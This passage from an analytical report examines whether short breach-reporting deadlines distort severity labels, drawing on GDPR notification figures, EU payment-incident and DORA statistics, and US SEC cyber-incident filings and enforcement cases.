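Bias could show up as labels bunched just below a threshold. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and Takáts describes how money launderers split large deposits into smaller ones that stay below the limit. A regulator could look for similar bunching in the recorded sizes of data breaches. California requires firms to notify the authorities as well as the victims when a breach affects more than 500 people. If firms recorded 90 breaches with 450 to 499 victims and 40 with 501 to 550, honest counting would be unlikely to explain the difference. The regulator would have to treat round numbers carefully, because an honest guess is more likely to be "about 500" than 487. It would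 also need records of the incidents below the threshold, which firms don't have to send to anyone.

Some excess of upgrades over downgrades is expected even without bias, because an incident at the lowest level can only move up. In the cost model, an unbiased organisation that labels all 1,000 incidents "probably not reportable" will eventually upgrade 100 and downgrade none. To detect bias, we can compare the number of upgrades with the probability that the organisation stated at the start, though few organisations write one down. If it correctly put the chance of an upgrade at 10% and the incidents are independent, it will usually upgrade between about 80 and 120. If it upgrades 250, its first estimates were too low, but that wouldn't show whether it lowered them deliberately or was too optimistic. An organisation that stops investigating once it has chosen a low label will have hardly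 any upgrades, so its first labels will look more accurate than they are.

Under a determination trigger, the timing of a finding may suggest that a company delayed it. A company might find an incident material the day after its quarterly results, or once a funding round has closed, although it had held the decisive facts for two weeks. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found related evidence in share trading. Managers were less likely to trade on news of a cyberattack before disclosing it where state law clearly required disclosure, but were inclined to trade on attacks they had withheld where the threshold left more to their discretion. Managers who trade on an attack are unlikely to be honestly unsure whether it matters. The date of a finding is weaker evidence by itself, because it may depend on when a committee meets or a forensic report arrives. It becomes suspicious when a dated log shows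 that the company learned nothing new between obtaining the decisive facts and making the finding.

The most direct evidence would come from a change in the deadline alone. A legislature could give some organisations five days to report instead of three, and keep the threshold, penalties and form the same. If their severity labels then changed compared with those of other organisations, the deadline would be the likely cause. The EU's planned move from 72 to 96 hours would provide this evidence only if nothing else about the reporting duty changed at the same time.

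Even then, a researcher would need the first labels and the eventual facts for unreported incidents, as well as the number of reports. Take the two organisations from the cost model, with 1,000 incidents each. Under a three-day deadline, they send 1,000 reports between them and miss 100 reportable incidents. With five days, they send 340 and miss 40. A researcher who counted only the reports would see a drop of two-thirds and might conclude that the longer deadline had made the organisations secretive, when they had become more accurate. Under the GDPR, an authority could get some of the information on unreported incidents from controllers' own records of unreported breaches.

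## Do European breach notifications show too little reporting or too much?

European authorities hold a very large collection of reports written under short deadlines, which can reveal over-reporting but not under-reporting. A notification shows that an organisation thought an incident serious enough to report, and a later correction shows that it overrated the severity. If an organisation rated an incident too low to report and never revised that rating, the authority received nothing. Evidence of underrating therefore has to come from late reports, investigations, or outside estimates of the number of incidents.

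### Notifications under the GDPR

Organisations in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) and the UK notified an average of 443 personal data breaches a day in the year to 27 January 2026, or about 162,000 over the year, according to the law firm DLA Piper's annual *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026). The daily average rose from 363 the year before and passed 400 for the first time.

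| Country | Notifications, year to January 2025 | Notifications, year to January 2026 | Latest year, per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 33,471 | 39,773 | 223.8 |
| Denmark | 7,165 | 9,982 | 167.1 |
| Ireland | 5,730 | 5,906 | 112.9 |
| Poland | 14,286 | 19,065 | 49.3 |
| Germany | 27,829 | 34,467 | 41.0 |
| UK | 9,918 | 10,603 | 15.5 |
| France | 4,377 | 9,335 | 13.7 |
| Belgium | 1,509 | 1,218 | 10.2 |
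| Spain | 2,989 | 3,033 | 6.4 |
| Italy | 2,400 | 2,465 | 4.0 |
| Romania | 61 | 249 | 1.4 |

DLA Piper had only part of the year's data for several countries, including the Netherlands, Germany, Belgium and Italy, and filled in the rest by assuming the same daily rate. Some authorities have also changed how they record notifications. Small differences in the table therefore mean little, but the Dutch rate is 55 times the Italian one, which is too large a difference for rounding or extrapolation to explain.

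All of these countries have the same 72-hour deadline, including the UK, which kept the GDPR's rules when it left the EU. If organisations everywhere notified at the Dutch rate, the total would be about 1.2 million a year, compared with about 21,000 at the Italian rate. A 72-hour deadline is compatible with both rates, whatever its effect on the first judgement of severity.

Some of the gap reflects real differences in the number of breaches. Ireland hosts the European headquarters of many technology companies, which notify the Irish authority of breaches that affect people across the EU. But the Netherlands reports 22 times as many breaches per head as Belgium, a neighbour with a similar economy, and the true difference is unlikely to be that large.

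Custom probably explains a good part of it. The Netherlands introduced a national duty to report data leaks in January 2016, more than two years before the GDPR applied, so Dutch organisations already had the forms and were used to reporting. The legal test also leaves room for habit. If a hospital posts one patient's test results to the wrong address, a privacy officer can argue either way about whether a risk to that patient is "unlikely". If other hospitals always report such letters, she will report hers, but if none of them do, she will probably just record it in the internal register.

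The effect of enforcement is harder to judge from these figures. Italy has imposed about €277 million in GDPR fines since 2018, the fifth-highest total in the survey, but has one of the lowest notification rates. Denmark has the third-highest rate (tiny Liechtenstein is second), although its authority can only recommend fines for the courts to decide. Penalties could still matter, because the totals cover every kind of GDPR violation, and a company can learn little from a fine for unlawful advertising about what would happen if it didn't report a breach. The cost model depends on the chance that someone discovers an unreported breach and on the penalty that follows, and these totals don't isolate either.

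The 22% rise is also hard to interpret. In the opening pages of its survey, DLA Piper attributes it to cyberattacks, but a little later it calls the cause unclear. It suggests that media attention may also have contributed, as may new laws such as NIS2 and DORA that make companies think about reporting. The country figures suggest a mixture of causes, because a general wave of attacks should have raised notifications more evenly. Notifications more than doubled in France, rose by a third in Poland and by 1% in Spain, and fell slightly in Finland.

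Notification counts also contain no severity labels. Spain's total would be low if its companies judged risks as Dutch companies do but detected fewer breaches, or if they detected just as many but called most of them harmless.

### Complaints about unnecessary notifications

The best-known complaint about overreporting came from the UK in September 2018, less than four months after the GDPR took effect. James Dipple-Johnstone, then deputy commissioner at the Information Commissioner's Office, told a business conference that the office was getting about 500 calls a week on its breach line. In about a third of them, the caller decided after talking to an officer that the breach didn't need reporting. He said some organisations were reporting to be on the safe side or because they thought they had to report everything.

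This is better evidence about labels than any national total, because someone discussed the facts of each case. But it covers only the first months of a new law, when organisations were nervous, and only the organisations that called. Those that had already decided their breach was harmless didn't call. The caution may also have worn off. UK organisations now file about 200 notifications a week, although notifications are not quite the same as calls.

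More recent complaints are that there are too many notifications. DLA Piper, a law firm whose clients the authorities regulate, describes the authorities as inundated and keen to "stem the flood". In the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus* statement of February 2026, the authorities themselves backed a proposal to require notification only of high-risk breaches and to allow more time for it.

That support is not evidence of overreporting. The GDPR's present threshold is low, so companies must report a breach that carries a small but real risk. If an authority receives thousands of these notifications, the threshold is too low for its staff to handle, but the companies may have been right to send every one. To show overreporting, the authority would have to count the notifications that fell below the existing threshold, as the British officers in effect did on the phone.

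### Late notifications

Decisions against companies that notified late show what happened inside a few of them. In December 2020, Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Twitter €450,000 over a bug that had made some users' protected tweets public. Twitter notified the Commission on 8 January 2019, about two days late, because the Commission found that it should have been aware of the breach by 3 January at the latest. The American parent company had already recognised a possible data protection problem, but its staff didn't bring in the data protection officer promptly when they opened the incident ticket. The invented pharmacy had a similar problem, because its lawyers couldn't see a ticket below level 2.

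In a case with a longer delay, the Dutch authority fined Booking.com €475,000 for reporting a breach 22 days late. Criminals had obtained the data of more than 4,000 customers by tricking hotel staff. The authority held that Booking.com knew of the breach on 13 January 2019 but did not report it until 7 February.

Neither case shows a company giving a breach a low severity rating because 72 hours was too short. Twitter was late because the information took too long to reach the responsible person, and Booking.com missed the deadline by much more than a day. Both companies would also have missed the 96-hour deadline now under discussion.

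Both companies also reported eventually, as any company fined for lateness must have done. A company that never reported can appear in such decisions only if somebody else discovers the breach, so the decisions are a poor guide to how often companies stay silent. Counting these decisions also understates enforcement, because authorities can instead punish a failure to investigate under the GDPR's security rules. DLA Piper reports that when the UK regulator fined the outsourcing firm Capita £14 million in October 2025, its findings included a failure to respond properly to security alerts.

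Surveys can reach companies that never told anyone about a breach, but only to the extent that respondents are candid and the questions are precise. Bitdefender's question about keeping breaches confidential was too broad to measure how often companies unlawfully failed to report them.

### Few reports under the cybersecurity directives

The counts are far lower under the EU's cybersecurity laws. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, collected 1,340 incident reports for 2024, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025). That year fell mostly under the first NIS Directive, since member states had until October 2024 to put NIS2 into national law. The total doesn't separate early warnings from fuller reports.

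The Commission's staff compared this with an estimate of 188,800 incidents a year. They based the estimate on a survey of more than 4,000 organisations by Cloudflare, which sells protection against cyberattacks. In that survey, 40% of organisations had at least one incident a year. The staff calculated an average of 1.18 incidents per organisation and multiplied it by the roughly 160,000 entities that NIS2 covers.

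The reporting rate of 0.7%, found by dividing 1,340 reports by 188,800 incidents, is not meaningful because the survey counted incidents of any size, while the directives require reports only of significant ones. If 1% of the incidents were significant, the 1,340 reports would be 71% of the 1,888 required. If 10% were significant, they would be 7%. The estimate of incidents also uses the 160,000 entities under NIS2, although the older directive covered far fewer. The Commission used the two figures to calculate how much a single reporting portal would save, and it treats them as separate scenarios: €294,800 a year if companies go on reporting as they do, and €41.5 million if they report everything.

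The Commission says underreporting has long been a recognised problem, citing the European Court of Auditors and ENISA. It mentions complicated requirements and limited awareness as causes, but not short deadlines. However, companies told Commission officials in October 2025 that incident responders were losing time to reporting duties during emergencies. The number of duties makes this worse. In a study cited by the Commission, 82% of organisations had to notify more than one authority about a cyber incident, and 21% had to notify five.

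The Commission's cost figures make the low counts more puzzling. It estimates that a report takes 12 hours of staff time, or about €440, while small and medium-sized firms that it consulted put the full cost at between €500 and €35,000. In the cost model, failing to report a reportable incident costs €500,000 on average, so even a €35,000 report is worth filing if the incident has more than a 7% chance of being reportable. At €440, a firm should report practically everything. Firms that still don't report either don't know about the duty, think that nobody will notice, or fear consequences other than staff time, such as lawsuits.

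### Payment incidents: more than a quarter downgraded

The clearest official evidence about first labels comes from a now-defunct scheme under PSD2, the EU's payment services law, which required banks and other payment firms to report major operational and security incidents from January 2018. The *Consultation Paper on the revision of the Guidelines on major incident reporting* (2020), from the European Banking Authority (EBA), reviews the scheme's first two years, in which the EBA and the European Central Bank received 5,763 reports.

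It found that firms had reclassified, or should have reclassified, 27% of the reported major incidents as non-major. These incidents had been rated too high under rules that set a first deadline of four hours. The EBA considered this normal, because its guidelines told firms to report incidents that would probably reach the thresholds as well as those that already had. Much of the 27% thus came from firms following instructions. If firms never had to downgrade an incident, they would be reporting too late to give early warning.

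Firms had downgraded about 16% of the incidents without formally reclassifying them. If these are part of the 27%, as they appear to be, counting only formal reclassifications would have given about 11%. Any later statistic from a similar scheme could also miss informal downgrades.

There is no comparable figure for incidents that were classified too low. If a bank upgrades an incident from minor to major on the third day, its first report looks like any other, and it files no report at all if it wrongly leaves the incident at minor. The EBA proposed a separate field for the date of classification, a partial remedy that DORA's form now includes.

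The review also found that only about 38% of banks had ever submitted a report, and only around 6% of payment institutions and e-money firms. Over the two years, firms averaged less than one report each in some countries and up to seven in others. The EBA accepted that many firms might have had no major incident. But it also suspected, partly from what a few national authorities had told it, that some firms, especially small ones, didn't know the rules or were deliberately not reporting.

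Under the same deadline and criteria, some firms reported too much and others perhaps too little. An average across the two groups would hide both patterns, as would a simple answer to whether a four-hour deadline raises or lowers severity ratings. A large bank with a compliance department and weekly calls from its supervisor has good reason to report any incident that might qualify, while a small e-money firm that has never heard from its supervisor may not read the guidelines.

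A "high level of internal escalation" counted towards classifying an incident as major, so alerting the executives brought a firm closer to having to report. This gave managers a reason not to escalate. The EBA instead noted that the criterion was very subjective and that cautious firms could trigger it too readily. That was a fair reading of the reports it had, but those reports would not include incidents that firms had kept from their executives to avoid reporting them.

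### Why the EBA moved the start of the four hours

The EBA consultation listed missed deadlines among the faults in firms' reporting. In response, the EBA proposed simpler forms and dropped the updates due every three working days. It also changed the start of the four-hour deadline for the first report from when a firm detects an incident to when it classifies it, though the EBA called this a clarification.

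The old deadline of four hours from detection left very little time to judge severity. If a bank's overnight payments failed at 02:00 on a Tuesday and it noticed at once, its report was due by 06:00, before most of the people who could estimate the number of affected customers had come to work. CSSF (2021), Luxembourg's financial regulator, explained that under the final 2021 guidelines a firm should classify an incident within 24 hours of detecting it and report it within four hours of classifying it. The same bank now had until 02:00 on Wednesday to classify the failure and, if it used all of that time, until 06:00 to report it. The Bank of Italy described the same change in a notice reposted on regalert.today, but kept a limit of two hours from classification for significant banks.

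The EBA's stated concern was that firms were missing the four-hour deadline. It did not say that four hours was too short for an accurate label. Firms could have missed the deadline because they were still assessing the incident, or because they were short of staff or careless. When it announced the final text, the EBA (2021) cited simpler reporting, a lighter burden and a focus on incidents with significant impact. The change is good evidence that a regulator considered four hours from detection impractical, but much weaker evidence that the old rule had distorted anyone's judgement.

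Moving the trigger made the definition of "classification" much more important. One *Response to consultation paper on the draft revised Guidelines on major incident* asked the EBA for a more detailed definition. A firm might count an incident as classified when an analyst marks the ticket as major, or only when a committee confirms it the next afternoon. The 24-hour limit in the final guidelines made the definition matter much less, because a firm that stretched it could gain a day at most.

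The switch is a poor version of the before-and-after test described in the last section, because the EBA proposed to change the thresholds in the same package. If the share of downgraded incidents had fallen from 27%, the extra day would have been only one plausible cause. The EBA wanted to raise the main threshold for affected transactions from €5 million to €15 million, which it expected to remove 30% of the reports that rested on that criterion alone. It also proposed to discount some outages of an hour or less. With fewer borderline incidents in the scheme, the number of downgrades would probably have changed even if the deadline had stayed at four hours.

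The guidelines lapsed on 17 January 2025, when DORA replaced them (EBA, *Guidelines on major incidents reporting under PSD2*). DORA kept the deadline of four hours after a firm classifies an incident as major, and also requires the first report within 24 hours of the firm becoming aware of the incident. A firm that classifies the incident as major after those 24 hours still has four hours from classification to report it.

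### The first year of DORA

The *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026), from the EU's three supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets (the ESAs), gives the first official statistics under DORA. Financial firms reported 3,383 major incidents for 2025, or 0.18 for each firm that DORA covers. Banks averaged 0.57 and payment firms 0.23. The ESAs give several reasons for these higher rates, including that both sectors had already been reporting since 2018. As with the Dutch data breaches, experience with an earlier reporting duty seems to increase the number of reports.

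The count also changes for reasons unrelated to how firms judge severity. When the eurozone's main payment system, TARGET2, failed for several hours in February 2025, every firm for which the outage qualified as major had to report it, so one hardware fault produced a peak in the statistics. The blackout in Spain and Portugal caused another peak in April. Among trade repositories and similar data services, one firm inflated the whole sector's figure by applying the criteria in its own way for much of the year.

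Most of the reported incidents did little measurable damage. Almost 60% affected no clients or fewer than 1,000, and 58% affected no transactions or fewer than 1,000. Firms put the cost at zero in nearly 40% of cases and at less than €1,000 in another 10%. The ESAs suggest that firms detected and contained the incidents quickly. That may be right, but the figures would look the same if cautious firms had labelled many modest incidents as major, or if the criteria were too easy to meet. Duration and downtime was one of the two criteria that firms met most often, and a service can be down for hours while few people try to use it. The cost figures are also doubtful, because firms should have included the time staff spent handling the incident, and a major incident is very unlikely to have taken none.

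Cybersecurity incidents made up only 10% of the total, which the ESAs read as a sign that firms' defences work. The low figure can't support that conclusion by itself, since undetected and unreported attacks would lower it too. The reporting criteria may also lower the figure. In the payment scheme, security incidents were just 5% of the reports, and the EBA concluded that the thresholds were missing some important ones. If an intruder reads files for a week without interrupting any service, the incident scores low on downtime and failed transactions, so a firm can apply the criteria correctly and still rate its severity too low.

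The ESAs use the word "underreporting" once, about payment-related incidents. They mean that firms reported these incidents but may not have ticked every box that applied on the form.

The report gives no rate of reclassification. It covers only incidents with a final report by 5 February 2026, partly to exclude incidents that firms might still downgrade. This removed about 15% of the incidents notified in 2025, or roughly 600. Some of these will have been recent or slow to resolve, while others will have had overdue final reports. The ESAs plan to help national authorities follow up on the overdue reports during 2026.

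Firms' follow-up reports are not always informative either. AFME, a lobby group for banks and other financial firms, complains that firms it has heard from typically send the same information again when the 72 hours before DORA's second report include a weekend. AFME has an interest in lighter rules, but the EBA said much the same in 2020 about the payment scheme's three-day updates, and abolished them for that reason. A second report sent on time therefore doesn't show that the firm has reconsidered its severity label.

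It should be possible to calculate a reclassification rate for DORA, because the form reproduced in Springlex's *Annex II Data glossary and instructions for the reporting of major incidents* lists "major incident reclassified as non-major" as a separate type of submission. That rate would not be comparable with the EBA's 27%. Under the payment guidelines, firms had to reclassify an incident that stopped meeting the criteria at some point. Under DORA, in the text on Glama, they reclassify only if the incident "at no time fulfilled" them. If a bank reports an outage because it expects it to reach the threshold, and the outage ends just short, both schemes would count a downgrade. If the outage crosses the threshold and the bank later judges that it no longer meets the criteria, only the older scheme would count one. DORA's rate should therefore be lower even if banks are as cautious as before.

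## What have US companies done under a deadline that starts with their own finding of materiality?

Form 8-K filings are public, unlike European notifications. A US company that discloses a cyber incident on Form 8-K must choose a section. Item 1.05 is for incidents that the company has found material. Item 8.01, "other events", is optional, has no deadline and implies no such finding. The choice between them therefore works as a crude severity label for the incidents that companies disclose.

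### From Item 1.05 to Item 8.01

The rule took effect on 18 December 2023. The law firm Debevoise studied the first 11 companies to file under Item 1.05 and found that eight had filed within four business days of detecting the incident, even though the four days start only when the company finds the incident material. Nine of the 11 named no material impact. Item 1.05 is meant for incidents already found to be material, but these companies typically wrote that they had not determined whether the incident was reasonably likely to affect their finances.

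On 21 May 2024, Erik Gerding, who ran the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance, asked companies to stop doing this. His statement, reproduced in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Corporation Finance Chief Addresses Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents* (2024), encouraged them to use another item, such as 8.01, for incidents they considered immaterial or had not yet judged. Otherwise, he warned, investors might mistake immaterial incidents for material ones, or material ones for immaterial. The statement had no legal force. A company that files under Item 8.01 before judging materiality must still judge it, and must file again under Item 1.05 if it finds the incident material.

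SEC staff also sent 14 letters to Item 1.05 filers in the two months after the statement, according to Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025). One went to AT&T, which had filed in July 2024 after hackers stole the call and text records of nearly all its customers. AT&T had not determined whether the theft would affect its finances, and it argued that an incident can be material without having a material impact to disclose. The staff disagreed. But Hunton, another law firm, reports that several companies later made a similar argument and the staff did not object further, while other companies conceded that they might have misread the rule.

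After the statement, most companies used Item 8.01.

| Period | Companies filing under Item 1.05 | Companies filing under Item 8.01 | Share under Item 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2023 to 21 May 2024 | 17 | 6 | 74% |
| 22 May to 31 December 2024 | 9 | 28 | 24% |
| 1 March to 18 August 2026 | 13 | 17 | 43% |

The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from Debevoise. Companies that filed first under Item 8.01 and later under Item 1.05 appear in both columns (three in 2024, one in 2026). Greenberg Traurig counted 26 filings under Item 8.01 and 15 under Item 1.05 from April 2024 to early 2025, which makes the change look smaller. Six of those 15 came before Gerding's statement, judging by the dates in *Cybersecurity Disclosures*, a catalogue from the data vendor edgar.tools.

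The catalogue lists 15 new filings under Item 1.05 in 2025, compared with 26 in the rule's first year. Another 14 companies had filed under it by 18 August 2026, so the decline seems to have ended.

### Caution, relabelling or obedience

The statement had little effect on how many companies disclosed incidents, but companies changed what they called them afterwards. In the five months or so before it, 23 companies disclosed incidents. In just over seven months after it, 34 did, counting the three that used both items once. That is about four and a half a month in both periods.

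The simplest explanation is that companies did what the regulator asked. Two of the 17 companies that used Item 1.05 before the statement named a material impact in their first filing, compared with five of the nine that used it afterwards. We'd expect this if, after the statement, companies mainly stopped reporting incidents under Item 1.05 that had never belonged there.

Caution could explain the same figures. A 2024 report by the law firm Paul Hastings examined 75 disclosures by 48 companies and found that fewer than 10% described a material impact. IT Brew's *SEC cyber rule brought more disclosures in first year* (2025) reports that Michelle Reed, one of the report's lead authors, attributed this to fear of SEC enforcement over a failure to disclose. In the cost model, such companies face a high penalty for silence and a low one for an unnecessary report, so they report nearly everything.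 Item 8.01 let them disclose an incident, so that nobody could easily accuse them of hiding it, without conceding that it mattered to investors.

Some companies may, less innocently, use Item 8.01 for incidents that they suspect are material. Filings under it are considerably shorter, as Greenberg Traurig notes, and a company can describe its assessment as unfinished. Only three of the 28 companies that used Item 8.01 after the statement later moved to Item 1.05. The other 25 incidents may all have been immaterial, or some companies may never have finished their assessments. The filings alone can't settle this, because the companies had no duty to publish the relevant facts.

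Two filings from July 2026 show how much discretion the materiality test leaves companies. SR Bancorp, the parent of a small bank, disclosed that an intruder had reached customers' names and Social Security numbers held by an outside accountancy firm. Navient, a student loan company, disclosed that an intruder had reached the same types of customer data at an outside law firm. SR Bancorp filed under Item 8.01 and Navient under Item 1.05. Both may have been right, because materiality depends partly on the number of customers affected and the size of the company.

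Not all companies have followed the guidance. In June 2026, River Financial, a bank holding company hit by ransomware, filed under Item 1.05 before it had decided whether the attack was material.

### The days before the deadline starts

By Debevoise's count, companies reporting under Item 1.05 in the rule's first year took a median of 4.5 business days to file after detecting the incident, and nearly half filed within four. Eight of the first 11 filed that quickly, so only about four of the next 15 can have done so. Later filers evidently took more time to investigate, as Debevoise and other law firms were advising.

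These figures measure the time from detection to filing, so they don't show when a company decided that the incident was material. The edgar.tools analysis found a date for that decision in only 12 of 71 filings, and nine of those 12 met the four-day deadline. The vendor extracts such details with AI, so its figures may contain errors. Eight companies that filed in 2026 gave dates for each step.

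| Company | Learned of the incident | Found it material | Days between | Filed under Item 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iRhythm | 8 June | 10 June | 2 | 15 June |
| CB Financial Services | 5 May | 7 May | 2 | 11 May |
| West Pharmaceutical Services | 4 May | 7 May | 3 | 11 May |
| CareCloud | 16 March | 24 March | 8 | 27 March |
| AdaptHealth | 15 June | 27 June | 12 | 2 July |
| Bitcoin Depot | 23 March | 6 April | 14 | 8 April |
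| Navient | 8 June | 29 June | 21 | 2 July |
| Stryker | 11 March | 9 April | 29 | 9 April |

All eight companies met the deadline, reporting within five calendar days of finding the incident material. Reaching that finding took between two and 29 days, with a median of ten. Almost all the variation in total time therefore comes from the period before the finding, for which the rule sets no number of days. A 72-hour deadline running from discovery would have expired before five of the eight companies had reached a finding.

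A long interval doesn't prove that a company was stalling. Stryker, a maker of medical devices, disclosed on 11 March, under Item 8.01, that an attack that day had disrupted its operations worldwide. It found the incident material on 9 April, nine days after the quarter ended, because of the effect on its operations and quarterly results. Investors knew about the attack from the first day, so the delay concealed little from them. But according to Gerding's statement, a sufficiently significant incident can be material before anyone knows its impact, and a worldwide disruption may well qualify. Bitcoin Depot's two weeks are harder to attribute to missing facts, because an intruder had moved about $3.7 million of Bitcoin out of its wallets, a loss the company could presumably measure quickly.

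CB Financial took two days to decide that an incident was material. Somebody had handled customers' Social Security numbers in an unauthorised AI application, and the bank based its finding on the volume and sensitivity of the data. A company that uses those criteria can decide much sooner than one that waits for an estimate of the financial damage.

Trio-Tech International, a small semiconductor company, is a rare public example of a company that first rated an incident low and later raised the rating. Ransomware encrypted files at its Singapore subsidiary on 11 March 2026, and the company judged the incident immaterial. On 18 March it learned that company data had been disclosed without authorisation. It changed its conclusion and filed under Item 1.05 two days later. Whether the company underclassified the incident at first depends on what its staff knew about stolen data in the first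 week.

Companies can also amend a filing. Half of the 26 first-year filers did so, but the edgar.tools catalogue, which runs to mid-June 2026, lists amendments for only four of the 15 filings from 2025. Greenberg Traurig found that amendments mostly reported that operations had resumed and that there was no material impact. It knew of none that confirmed a material impact, although Debevoise counted two. Many of the early incidents were therefore probably less serious than the choice of Item 1.05 suggested. Form 8-K lacks the box that DORA's form has for reclassifying an incident as non-major, so nobody can calculate a downgrade rate to compare with the 27% for European payment incidents.

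### Attacks that companies didn't disclose

Bloomberg Law's *2024's SEC Cybersecurity 8-Ks* (2025) reports that companies made far fewer filings in the rule's first year than the level of ransomware and other attacks had suggested. The unreported attacks may have been immaterial, and better evidence on concealment comes from before the rule.

Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, compared attacks that listed US firms had disclosed with attacks they had withheld and outsiders later discovered. Share prices fell by about 3.6% in the month when a withheld attack came to light, but by only about 0.7% for an attack the firm had disclosed. The paper concludes that managers withhold the more severe attacks. From the two price reactions, it estimates that managers disclose an attack only once investors already think there is a 40% chance that one has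 happened.

This is the strongest evidence that companies keep quiet about serious incidents, but the 3.6% is probably too high for withheld attacks in general. Outsiders are more likely to discover big attacks than small ones, so the sample is missing most of the minor attacks that firms withheld. Investors may also have been reacting partly to the concealment, because it reflects on the managers. The study shows that managers withhold bad news when they have discretion over disclosure. But these firms had no four-day deadline for disclosing cyber incidents, so the study can't show whether a deadline would make managers withhold bad news more or less often.

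Managers also have some choice about which day they disclose an incident. Foerderer and Schuetz (2022), in *Data Breach Announcements and Stock Market Reactions*, found signs that firms announce breaches when the media is occupied with other predictable news, which softens the market's response. A company can time a disclosure this way without changing the incident's severity label, and can do so more easily when the deadline starts with its own finding of materiality.

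Long gaps between an attack and its disclosure are weaker evidence of intent. Sangari and Dallal (2022), in *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents*, built a statistical model that insurers can use to estimate how many past incidents have yet to surface. Their example is the attack on Marriott, which occurred in 2014 and became public in 2018. They say such delays can come from fear for the company's reputation, failure to notice the attack, or slowness in working out what the attacker took, but their model measures only the total delay, whatever its cause.

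### What happens to the share price

A company that expects its share price to fall after it reports an incident has more incentive to choose a low severity label. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (Block, 2025) measured price changes from the day before an Item 1.05 filing to five trading days after it. Across 54 filings by 36 companies, share prices fell by 3.07% on average. Companies worth less than $2 billion saw an average fall of 7.49%, while larger ones saw an average rise of 0.43%.

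If these figures are about right, a large company would lose little of its market value, while one worth $500 million might lose $37 million. But the sample is small and the method rough. Block didn't subtract the movement of the wider market, which matters over six trading days. He also appears to have counted amendments as new incidents. He lists three incidents each for First American, UnitedHealth and Key Tronic, but the edgar.tools catalogue shows one original filing and two amendments for each. An amendment that reports restored operations may well raise the share price, so including such filings could hide part of the initial fall.

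The edgar.tools analysis found a similar pattern. Share prices fell after 41 of 61 filings, compared with about 30 if rises and falls were equally likely, and the median change was a 2.4% fall. Neither source can separate the effect of the filing from that of the incident. If an incident has stopped production, investors may sell their shares regardless of which item the company files under. A researcher could isolate the materiality label's effect on the share price only by comparing similar incidents filed under Items 1.05 and 8.01, and there are still very few to compare.

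### Cases about the first assessment

The SEC had brought no case under Item 1.05 by February 2025, according to Debevoise. But it had penalised several companies over how they judged or described earlier incidents.

The case most relevant to deadlines involved Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange. Under Regulation SCI, a rule for exchanges and other market infrastructure, a firm must notify the SEC of an intrusion immediately and send an update within 24 hours. It is exempt if it immediately concludes, or reasonably estimates, that the effect is minor, so a firm that can't yet tell must report.

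In April 2021 a third party warned Intercontinental Exchange of a possible intrusion through a previously unknown flaw in its remote-access system. The company soon found malicious code on one of its devices. Its staff didn't tell its subsidiaries' legal and compliance officers for several days, contrary to the company's own procedures. After four days the company concluded internally that the intrusion was minor. By then SEC staff, who were looking into similar reports, had already contacted it. In May 2024 Intercontinental Exchange agreed to pay $10 million for causing nine subsidiaries, including the New York Stock Exchange, to miss the notification.

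The firm violated the rule by taking four days to choose a label when the rule allowed no time for it, so the SEC didn't need to show that the final label was wrong. Two commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, objected to a $10 million penalty over an incident that turned out to be minor. Their complaint about the amount is fair, but if the rule excused every late report of a minor incident, firms could finish their assessments first and report only the serious incidents, late. As at Twitter, the delay arose because those who knew about the incident didn't tell those who had to report it, so the pressure of an immediate deadline can't have affected the judgement of lawyers who hadn't heard of the intrusion.

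In October 2024 the SEC settled with four technology companies breached in the SolarWinds campaign, in which hackers hid malicious code in widely used network software. Three learned of the intrusions in 2020, and the fourth, Mimecast, in 2021.

| Company | What it knew | What it told investors | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unisys | Two intrusions, with gigabytes of data taken | Described cyber risks as hypothetical | $4 million |
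| Avaya | The attacker had accessed at least 145 files in its cloud storage, as well as emails | Mentioned access to a "limited number" of emails | $1 million |
| Check Point | An intrusion had occurred | Described intrusions and their risks in generic terms | $995,000 |
| Mimecast | The attacker had taken source code and accessed many encrypted credentials | Left out the nature of the code and the number of credentials | $990,000 |

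According to the SEC, all four companies made the intrusions seem less serious to investors than their own information showed. This resembles underclassification, but a short deadline can't explain it. Unisys, Avaya and Check Point made their statements in periodic reports, weeks or months after learning of the intrusions, which was more time than any of the breach laws allow. The companies settled without admitting the findings, and Peirce and Uyeda dissented here too.

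Another settlement concerned how a bank judged severity. Flagstar agreed in December 2024 to pay about $3.5 million over its disclosures of a 2021 cyberattack that affected more than a million customers. According to Debevoise, the SEC found that the people responsible for disclosure had received regular updates on the incident. But the bank's procedures didn't tell them which factors made an incident material, who should decide or how to record the decision, and more time wouldn't have corrected those gaps.

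The SEC was less successful against SolarWinds itself. It argued, among other things, that SolarWinds staff had scored two earlier customer incidents too low under the company's incident response plan, so they never reached the executives responsible for disclosure. Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed this claim and most of the case in July 2024, reasoning that errors can occur even in a sound system. On that view, a company with sensible procedures doesn't break the rule on disclosure controls just because an employee misapplies the severity rubric.

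### The SEC's present position

The SEC has since retreated from enforcement of this kind. It dropped the rest of the SolarWinds case on 20 November 2025, according to *SEC cybersecurity disclosure rules 2026 update* (2026). ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations offer recommendations for revising SEC cybersecurity disclosures* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, asked for comments on reforming the wider set of disclosure rules that includes the cybersecurity provisions. Peirce and Uyeda had voted against the cybersecurity rule in 2023.

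Banking associations had already petitioned for the repeal of Item 1.05 in May 2025. DLA Piper's *The future of the SEC's cybersecurity disclosure rules* (2025) says their concerns are in line with those of the two commissioners. The associations argue that banks already report confidentially to their own regulators, and that a public filing shows attackers that a company is vulnerable. American Banker's *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule* points out that regulators would still learn promptly of a serious attack on a bank after a repeal, but investors would not. Researchers would also lose one of the few public records of companies' own severity labels.

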